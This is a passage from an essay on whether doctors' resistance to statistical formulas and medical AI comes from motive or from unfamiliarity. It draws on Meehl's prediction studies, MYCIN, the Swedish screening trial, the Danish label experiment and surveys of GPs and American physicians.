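Four decades later, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to business failures. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. "Clearly better" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

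Formulas had only a modest advantage on average. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put it at about 10 per cent. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistics in 67 studies of mental health, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a review across several fields that found an advantage of only 0.12 standard deviations. A clinician could fairly say that a formula was often no better, though Grove and Meehl would reply that it was usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

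Grove and Meehl answer 17 objections to formulas. One is that statistics describe groups, while each patient is unique. They reply with the example of a doctor who recommends an operation and, when the patient asks how many people die from it, says that the patient is unique and not a mere statistic. Another objection is that the studies do not apply to "me as an individual clinician". Grove and Meehl reply that if only one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, anyone who claims to be one of them should have a track record to prove it.

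Meehl himself had raised a more serious objection, the "broken leg" problem. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should overrule it. The difficulty is knowing when to do so. Clinicians in these studies often had extra facts of this kind and still seldom predicted better than the formula, so they probably overruled good predictions too often or weighed the facts inconsistently. Researchers have repeatedly found support for the second explanation. A formula built to imitate a clinician's own judgements predicts slightly better than the clinician, because it applies the same weights every time.

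Grove and Meehl answer the objections before discussing why clinicians hold them, and they say that this order keeps them from committing the genetic fallacy. They suggest that clinicians fear losing work, base their self-image on their expertise, are attached to their theories and dislike the idea of a computer outdoing a human mind. People now attribute almost the same motives to those who dismiss AI. But Grove and Meehl think that poor scientific education is probably the most important cause, and that it would explain the resistance even if nobody had a motive. Many practitioners had never heard of the comparisons. Grove and Meehl were frustrated participants in the dispute and did not measure any of the causes, so this ranking is a judgement. Still, they mainly blamed ignorance, although frustrated people are usually tempted to blame their opponents' motives.

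Some people who accepted the finding had reason to dislike it. Many researchers who ran the comparisons, including Meehl in one later study, had hoped the clinicians would do well. Robert Holt, who had criticised Meehl's position for decades, conceded in 1986 that clinicians were foolish to believe they could predict anything better than a suitable computer program.

### A program that passed its test

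Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, in the 1970s. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains that an early evaluation was encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore had eight specialists judge prescriptions without knowing who or what had written them. MYCIN and nine people had each prescribed for ten patients with meningitis.

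Eight specialists judged prescriptions for ten cases and found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65 per cent of the time. The figures for five medical school specialists who prescribed for the same cases ranged from 42.5 to 62.5 per cent. Each prescriber received 80 verdicts, so MYCIN got only two more favourable verdicts than the best of the five. It did at least as well as the specialists on these cases, but nobody tested whether patients would have fared better on its advice.

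Hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that it ran only in a research setting and needed further evaluation before routine use. Even after the 1979 result, a doctor who wanted its advice would have had to spend up to half an hour typing answers into a computer that had no access to the patient's records. It was also unclear who would be liable for a mistake. A doctor could believe the program gave excellent advice and still have no practical way to use it, so the fact that hospitals didn't adopt it is poor evidence that doctors dismissed it.

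### Accepted treatments that failed

Doctors have also accepted many practices too readily. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of *New England Journal of Medicine* articles to find medical reversals, in which an established practice turns out to be no better than a lesser one or than nothing. Of 1,344 articles that examined a medical practice, 363 tested an established one. According to HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common*, 146 of these (40.2 per cent) were reversals and 138 (38 per cent) confirmed the practice. The other 79 were inconclusive.

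Surgeons treating arthritis of the knee, for example, washed out the joint and smoothed the cartilage. This sounded sensible, and many patients felt better afterwards. In a trial published in 2002, surgeons gave some patients only cuts in the skin, and these patients improved as much as those who had the full operation. Surgeons earned money from the operation and wanted it to work, but they could have been misled without either motive. People tend to seek treatment when their pain is at its worst, so many will soon feel better whatever a surgeon does.

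Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) concluded from the review that about 40 per cent of current medical practices may be ineffective. That does not follow, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and a leading journal may prefer surprising results. The proportion also varies between fields. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 randomised trials of established practices in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, or about 13 per cent. Reversals are still common, and *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 of them.

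### Why some findings spread faster

Trials settled the argument about ulcers, but the one about formulas continued even after 136 studies. One likely reason is that formulas made a smaller difference. If ulcers return in 84 per cent of untreated patients and 21 per cent of treated ones, a doctor will notice the difference after treating a couple of dozen people. Clinicians who get 60 cases in 100 right, when a formula would have got 66, won't notice the difference without recording their results. Few clinicians did so, and the rest could sincerely report that their judgement worked well.

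A known mechanism makes a finding easier to accept, whether or not the finding is true. Handwashing seemed implausible because it had no known mechanism, even though the death rates supported it. Knee surgery had little good evidence, but its plausible mechanism made it easier to accept. Marshall and Warren grew the ulcer bacterium in a laboratory, and researchers found that it makes an enzyme that neutralises the acid around it. This removed the main theoretical objection, that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, before the best trials were complete.

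Guidelines tend to come after specialists have changed their minds, as in 1994, but they help spread the change. A family doctor can follow a guideline without reading the trials or admitting that the old treatment was a mistake. Doctors don't always act on what they believe, though. Almost all now accept that unwashed hands spread infection, yet busy doctors still skip washing them.

Payment probably matters too, since a surgeon earns a fee for operating and a psychologist earns nothing when a clerk applies a formula instead. But we can't tell from these cases how much it matters, because doctors who earn more from a treatment usually have more experience with it and may believe in it for that reason.

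### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die". Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in biomedical research. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died while still active, at an average age of 61, and the 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had recently published. They compared how each subfield changed after the death with how similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived changed over the same years.

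After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 per cent. The increase was largest, at about 38 per cent, for papers that later ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations. The additional authors were mostly newcomers from other fields, not established rivals, and they drew on more recent ideas.

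Few of the dead scientists had been in a position to keep newcomers out. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award government research grants, and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. In support, the rise was about 13 per cent after the deaths of especially highly cited scientists, and small enough to be due to chance after the deaths of the others.

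This is good evidence that a prominent person can affect which ideas a field explores, but we can learn little from it about whether that person was closed-minded. The newcomers' papers did not necessarily contradict the scientist's work, and the newcomers published no more in total than before, so they had partly moved from other topics. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than novices do. Braun's case is consistent with those studies, since he was younger than the man whose theory he rejected.

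## How doctors judge AI, and how their views have changed

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern deep learning, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton thought it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years."

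Hinton claimed that AI would read scans more accurately than people and that hospitals would then need few radiologists. The economist Gans recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that he found the argument compelling at the time. But when he and his co-authors examined it for a book, they concluded that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging for some years, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine when they had information it lacked.

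### Jobs and accuracy

The prediction about jobs was badly wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* cites an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400 in 2025, according to The Decoder, while its radiology department adopted more than 250 AI models.

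These figures are weak evidence of how well AI reads scans. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, so an American hospital could hardly dismiss its radiologists even if software outperformed them. Americans are also older and better insured than they were in 2016, which has raised demand for health care. Radiologists also do other work, such as advising colleagues and performing procedures.

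The best evidence on accuracy comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each scan as usual, and in the other, radiologists worked with AI. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the usual group, and the AI group had no more false alarms than the usual group. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

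Missed cancers, meaning those found between one screening and the next, were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be chance. If the two groups were the same size, the AI group had about 118 cancers for every 100 in the usual group. Screening found 74 and missed 26 in the usual group, and found 95 and missed 23 in the AI group. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding extra cancers. Some of those may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have harmed anyone, so the trial is better evidence that AI helps radiologists spot cancer than that it saves lives.

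*The New York Times* asked Hinton about his prediction in 2025. Stempniak reports in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that Hinton thought he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Hinton believed he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he now expected doctors and AI to interpret scans together.

The Swedish trial fits that expectation well. It does not prove his original claim about accuracy, because it did not test AI alone against radiologists. The correction also does not justify his advice to stop training radiologists, since better image analysis would be a reason to do so only if it left them with too little work. The New Republic's writer knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and they would have qualified during a shortage of radiologists.

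Hinton could easily have confused one task with a whole occupation without wishful thinking, though a critic could point out that he had spent decades on the technology he was praising. He also gave dates that let others check his forecast. Its failure is now a popular reason for doubting other forecasts about AI. It is a good reason to doubt that an occupation will disappear because a machine does one of its tasks well, but not to doubt the machine's performance on that task.

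### One test result under two names

In late 2025, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich ran a label experiment to test whether doctors weigh AI's advice fairly. The participants were 372 primary care physicians from about a fifth of Denmark's clinics (*AI adoption by human experts*, 2026).

The doctors read descriptions of six invented patients who might have a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics help only if bacteria are causing the symptoms, and the lab test for this takes two to four days, so doctors usually have to decide before seeing the result. For each patient, the doctors estimated the probability of a bacterial infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a positive or negative test result and answered both questions again.

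Huang and colleagues randomly assigned 193 doctors to see results from a dipstick, a familiar strip test for urine. The other 179 saw the prediction of an imaginary AI tool that had analysed the patient's medical records along with a dipstick result. Both groups were told that their test had a sensitivity of 80 per cent, meaning that 80 per cent of infected patients test positive, and a specificity of 60 per cent, meaning that 60 per cent of uninfected patients test negative.

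Under Bayes' rule, these two numbers determine how much a doctor should change their estimate that a patient is infected. A positive result appears in 80 per cent of infected patients and 40 per cent of uninfected ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. A negative result appears in 20 per cent of infected patients and 60 per cent of uninfected ones, so its ratio is 1/3. A doctor whose initial estimate is 50 per cent should therefore raise it to 67 per cent after a positive result or lower it to 25 per cent after a negative one, whichever test produced the result.

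The doctors changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, and by 7.6 points (41 per cent) less after an AI result.

Huang and colleagues also calculated how much weight the doctors gave to each kind of result. In simplified form, their model is

odds after the result = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^weight

A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the result. The last two columns leave out doctors who hardly responded to their test.

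| Result | Dipstick, all doctors | AI, all doctors | Dipstick, responders | AI, responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.07 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.26 |
| Negative | 1.12 | 0.55 | 1.17 | 0.77 |

If a doctor starts with an estimate of 50 per cent and gives a negative AI result a weight of 0.55, the estimate falls only to about 35 per cent, when the evidence justifies a fall to 25 per cent.

Much of the shortfall came from the 34.1 per cent of doctors in the AI group who moved their estimates by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. Only 6.7 per cent of the dipstick group did so. The remaining doctors in the AI group trusted positive AI results fully but gave too little weight to negative ones. Huang and colleagues think this is because doctors learn in training that this dipstick is better at ruling an infection out than at confirming it, but learn no similar rule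 for AI. With AI results, they moved their estimates about equally far in both directions.

Doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics dropped the plan 40 per cent of the time after a negative dipstick result, but about 15 percentage points less often after a negative AI result. This caution could do harm, because ignoring a negative AI result can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which help bacteria become resistant.

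### Motive or unfamiliarity?

As with the label penalties for art and text, the doctors' response to the word "AI" may have reflected their knowledge as well as their feelings. They had used dipsticks for years, and their own estimates of dipstick accuracy were close to the figures in the experiment, but they had only the researchers' word for the AI tool's accuracy. A doctor with no dislike of AI could reasonably have given the tool's results somewhat less weight for that reason. Giving them almost none is harder to justify, especially since the researchers asked doctors to assume that the tool had clinical approval.

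Before showing the doctors any ready-made answers, Huang and colleagues asked them to write down what they had considered. Doctors who mentioned the tool's accuracy, or that it used more data than they had, were more likely to follow it. Those who expressed distrust or complained that they could not see how it worked were more likely to ignore it. One wrote, "I don't trust AI yet", and another objected that the tool was a program "based on data and not clinical practice". Clinicians raised much the same objections to Meehl's formulas.

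None of the doctors mentioned legal liability, perhaps because patients in Denmark rarely sue. When sorting the comments, the researchers had no category for fears about jobs or status, and a doctor with such fears might not have noticed or admitted them.

Other comparisons give the livelihood explanation little support. Doctors near retirement have less to lose from AI, but age made no clear difference to whether doctors followed the tool. Neither did familiarity with generative AI, such as ChatGPT, or the quality of a clinic's prescribing. Doctors were more likely to ignore the tool if their clinics held more consultations by phone and used microscopes less, which suggests that general habits with technology matter. However, Huang and colleagues tested about 25 characteristics, so one or two of these links could easily be due to chance.

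In the last part of the experiment, doctors counted the same evidence twice, a mistake that a wish to resist AI would not explain. Every doctor now saw an AI result and a dipstick result for the same patient, and the two always agreed. Half the doctors learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the second result added little or nothing. Under Bayes' rule, they should have changed their estimates by 7.3 points less than doctors who had two independent results, but both groups changed them by almost the same amount. In a small set of comparable cases, seeing the redundant positive dipstick roughly doubled how often doctors prescribed antibiotics.

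Unfamiliarity explains much of what these doctors did, and the experiment gives no clear evidence of a motive. A sharper test would compare how doctors respond to AI results that agree with their first estimate and to those that contradict it. If doctors dislike being corrected by a machine, they should resist contradictory results more when they come from AI than when they come from a dipstick test.

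Reviews of the research can make doctors look more fearful than they are if they search specifically for studies of fear. Arvai, Katonai and Mesko (2025), in *Health Care Professionals’ Concerns About Medical AI and Psychological Barriers*, examined 32 studies and found worries about being replaced and losing a professional identity. They had searched for papers with words such as "fear" and "resistance" in the title or summary, yet they still describe health professionals' general attitude to medical AI as positive.

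### Following AI that is wrong

Doctors can also trust AI too much. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a drug of unknown effectiveness to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. Immediately after each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

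The AI's labels had no bearing on how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, patients in both categories had a 70 per cent chance of recovery with the drug and a 20 per cent chance without it. Yet the doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, though the correct answer for both was 50.

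In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 doctors gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the right answer was zero for both.

The labels probably misled the doctors partly by changing what they saw. An average doctor in the second experiment would have treated about 23 "highly sensitive" patients and seen 16 recover, but treated only 11 of the others and seen eight recover. The recovery rates are about the same, but 16 successes make a stronger impression than eight. To discover that the drug was useless, the doctor also had to notice how many untreated patients recovered.

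Most of these doctors did not catch the AI's false labels despite having every chance to, which suggests that they did not want it to fail. In the first experiment, their attitudes to AI made no significant difference to how often they gave the drug. However, Vinas and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human expert. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public trusted false labels in the same way without any mention of AI, so the doctors may trust classifications whatever the source.

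The Danish doctors knew the illness, had symptoms to go on and could fall back on their own judgement, while those in Vinas and colleagues' experiments knew only what they could learn about the disease from the AI and their own results. Doctors may therefore discount AI where they feel competent and defer to it where they do not. That would be sensible if their confidence matched their accuracy, but both groups misread the evidence. Knowable Magazine describes both dangers in radiology, where doctors sometimes rely too heavily on AI and sometimes wrongly dismiss it.

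### Eight years of British GPs

The health researcher Charlotte Blease has surveyed British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) about AI repeatedly since 2018, which can show how their views have changed. That year, she and her colleagues asked 720 GPs whether technology would ever be able to fully replace doctors at six tasks, performing at least as well as the average GP (Blease, Bernstein and colleagues, 2018, *Computerization and the future of primary care*).

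Ninety-four per cent of the GPs thought this unlikely for empathic care, 68 per cent for diagnosis, just over 60 per cent for referrals and treatment plans, and only 20 per cent for paperwork. Opinion was almost evenly split on prognosis, the prediction of how an illness will develop. In written comments, many GPs described communication and empathy as exclusively human skills, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care*.

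The GPs expected machines to take over a chore and leave them the work that earns doctors respect. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, but so would an honest guess in 2018 about which tasks were easiest to automate. If the GPs were protecting their profession, one might expect unhappy GPs to protect it less. Nearly four in ten were dissatisfied with their careers, and a similar share reported burnout, yet their answers did not differ from their colleagues'. Among GPs who did expect machines to take over diagnosis, the older ones expected it sooner.

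After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Blease and her colleagues began asking GPs whether they had used generative AI in their clinical work. In 2024, 20 per cent said they had. In the 2025 survey the figure was 25 per cent, or 249 of 1,005 GPs (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025, *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*). A year later it was 52 per cent of 1,004 GPs (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026, *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*).

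The 2026 paper in one place gives this rise as 24 percentage points, but the 2025 figure makes it 27. A rise of 24 points would fit a starting figure of 28 per cent, which a different survey of GPs had found. The rise among all GPs may differ, because the respondents were volunteers from one professional website. The question also covered anyone who had deliberately used such a tool, however rarely.

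In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2025) sorted written comments from 611 GPs in the 2025 survey into themes. A major theme was unfamiliarity. One GP who had not used the tools wrote "The great unknown for me", and many asked for training. Others were hostile or afraid for the profession. One hoped to retire "before all this nonsense takes over", while another expressed alarm rather than denial, calling GPs "a dying breed".

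In the newest survey, from January 2026, 41 per cent of GPs expected their core skills to remain largely unchanged over the next ten years, while 34 per cent expected AI to change which skills mattered most and 16 per cent expected it to replace some of them. Nearly half called generative AI a helpful collaborator, about a fifth called it a simple tool like a stethoscope, and 10 per cent saw it as a potential competitor. Looking 20 years ahead, 59 per cent thought AI would significantly reshape the job but leave GPs central to care.

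The figures for doubt, 68 per cent in 2018 and 41 per cent in 2026, are not directly comparable because the survey questions differed. The 2018 question was whether machines could *ever* fully replace doctors at a task, and the 2026 question was about reliance on traditional skills within a decade. The later answers may also depend on what a GP counts as a core skill. A GP who thinks the job is mainly listening to patients can expect AI to make most diagnoses and still say that core skills will not change. This lets GPs choose a flattering definition, as people can with the vague traits in Dunning's research.

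The GPs' forecast of "largely unchanged" also has some basis, since medicine changes slowly and radiologists have kept their jobs for a decade after Hinton's warning. But these GPs answered before most of the striking AI results of 2026, and GPs surveyed now might answer differently.

### American doctors and their colleagues

American doctors' use of AI has grown much faster than their enthusiasm for it. The table combines figures from three surveys reported in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026).

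| Share of doctors | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one purpose in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
| See an advantage for patient care | 65% | 69% | 76% |
| More excited than concerned | 30% | 35% | 37% |

The association's headline figure for 2026 is 81 per cent, but that includes doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The list of possible uses also grew from 15 to 17, which may have added slightly to the rise.

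One set of answers does look somewhat self-serving. Seventy per cent of doctors were clearly worried that AI would cause medical students and trainees to lose skills. About 40 per cent had the same worry about their colleagues and 28 per cent about themselves. Experienced doctors may well be at less risk than students who have yet to learn the skills, but it is less obvious why so many would be at less risk than their own colleagues. Some may have been thinking of just one or two colleagues who seemed likely to rely on AI too much.

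Doctors may also speak differently about AI depending on who is listening. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Haiyang Yang and colleagues had 276 clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a doctor and rate the doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used generative AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when the doctor relied on it as the main tool for deciding.

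On average, the raters thought AI could make clinical decisions somewhat more accurate, so they were not simply hostile to it. They may have reasoned that a good decision is weaker evidence of a doctor's skill if the doctor relied heavily on AI to reach it. That inference is fair, though patients may care more about whether the decision is right.

The lower rating gives doctors a reason to hide that they use AI, or to sound more doubtful about it than they are. Like Kahan's barber, a doctor who pretends to have doubts for long enough may come to believe them. If many doctors hide their use, surveys will understate it, and each doctor will think colleagues disapprove more than they do.

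### Did use change opinion, or opinion change use?

In the American surveys, the share of doctors using AI rose by 34 percentage points between 2023 and 2026, while the share who were more excited than concerned rose by seven. Even if every newly excited doctor was also a new user, only about one in five new users had become more excited than concerned. This is a rough calculation, because the surveys questioned different doctors each year, but it suggests that many doctors started using AI without becoming enthusiastic about it.

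Practical circumstances probably explain much of the growth. In the 2026 British survey, 58 per cent of GPs in the largest practices used generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in the smallest. A year earlier, GPs whose employers encouraged them to use it were more likely to do so. So were the few whose employers had banned it, perhaps because employers introduced bans after noticing that staff were using it. The tools have also become easier to use. MYCIN required up to half an hour of typing, whereas 41 per cent of British GPs who use AI now have software that produces notes during the consultation.

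Most doctors who try AI seem to find it useful. Among British GPs who had used it, 71 per cent said in 2025 that it reduced their workload, and 70 per cent said so in 2026, although the number of users in the survey had doubled. The later users may have been no harder to please than the earlier ones, or the tools may have improved enough to satisfy them.

Using AI often does not necessarily make doctors expect more from it. British GPs aged 35 or under used AI the most, yet 35 per cent of them called it a simple tool, compared with 14 per cent of those aged 56 or over. Daily use may make AI seem ordinary, but young GPs also have the longest careers ahead of them, and so the strongest reason to hope it stays a simple tool.

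Feedback may matter more than use alone. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues in which radiologists examined lung scans with AI and received feedback over time. They became more productive and rejected the AI's advice less often, though they still rejected some of it. The Danish doctors could not learn this way because they never found out whether the tool had been right.

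A trial could test whether using AI changes doctors' opinions of it. Randomly chosen clinics would get an accurate AI tool a year before the others, and their doctors would be told each week how often it had been right. Researchers would question both groups before and after that year. If the doctors with the tool came to trust it about as much as its accuracy warranted, unfamiliarity had been the main obstacle. If many still ignored it after a year of seeing it succeed, it would be much more reasonable to suspect motivated reasoning.
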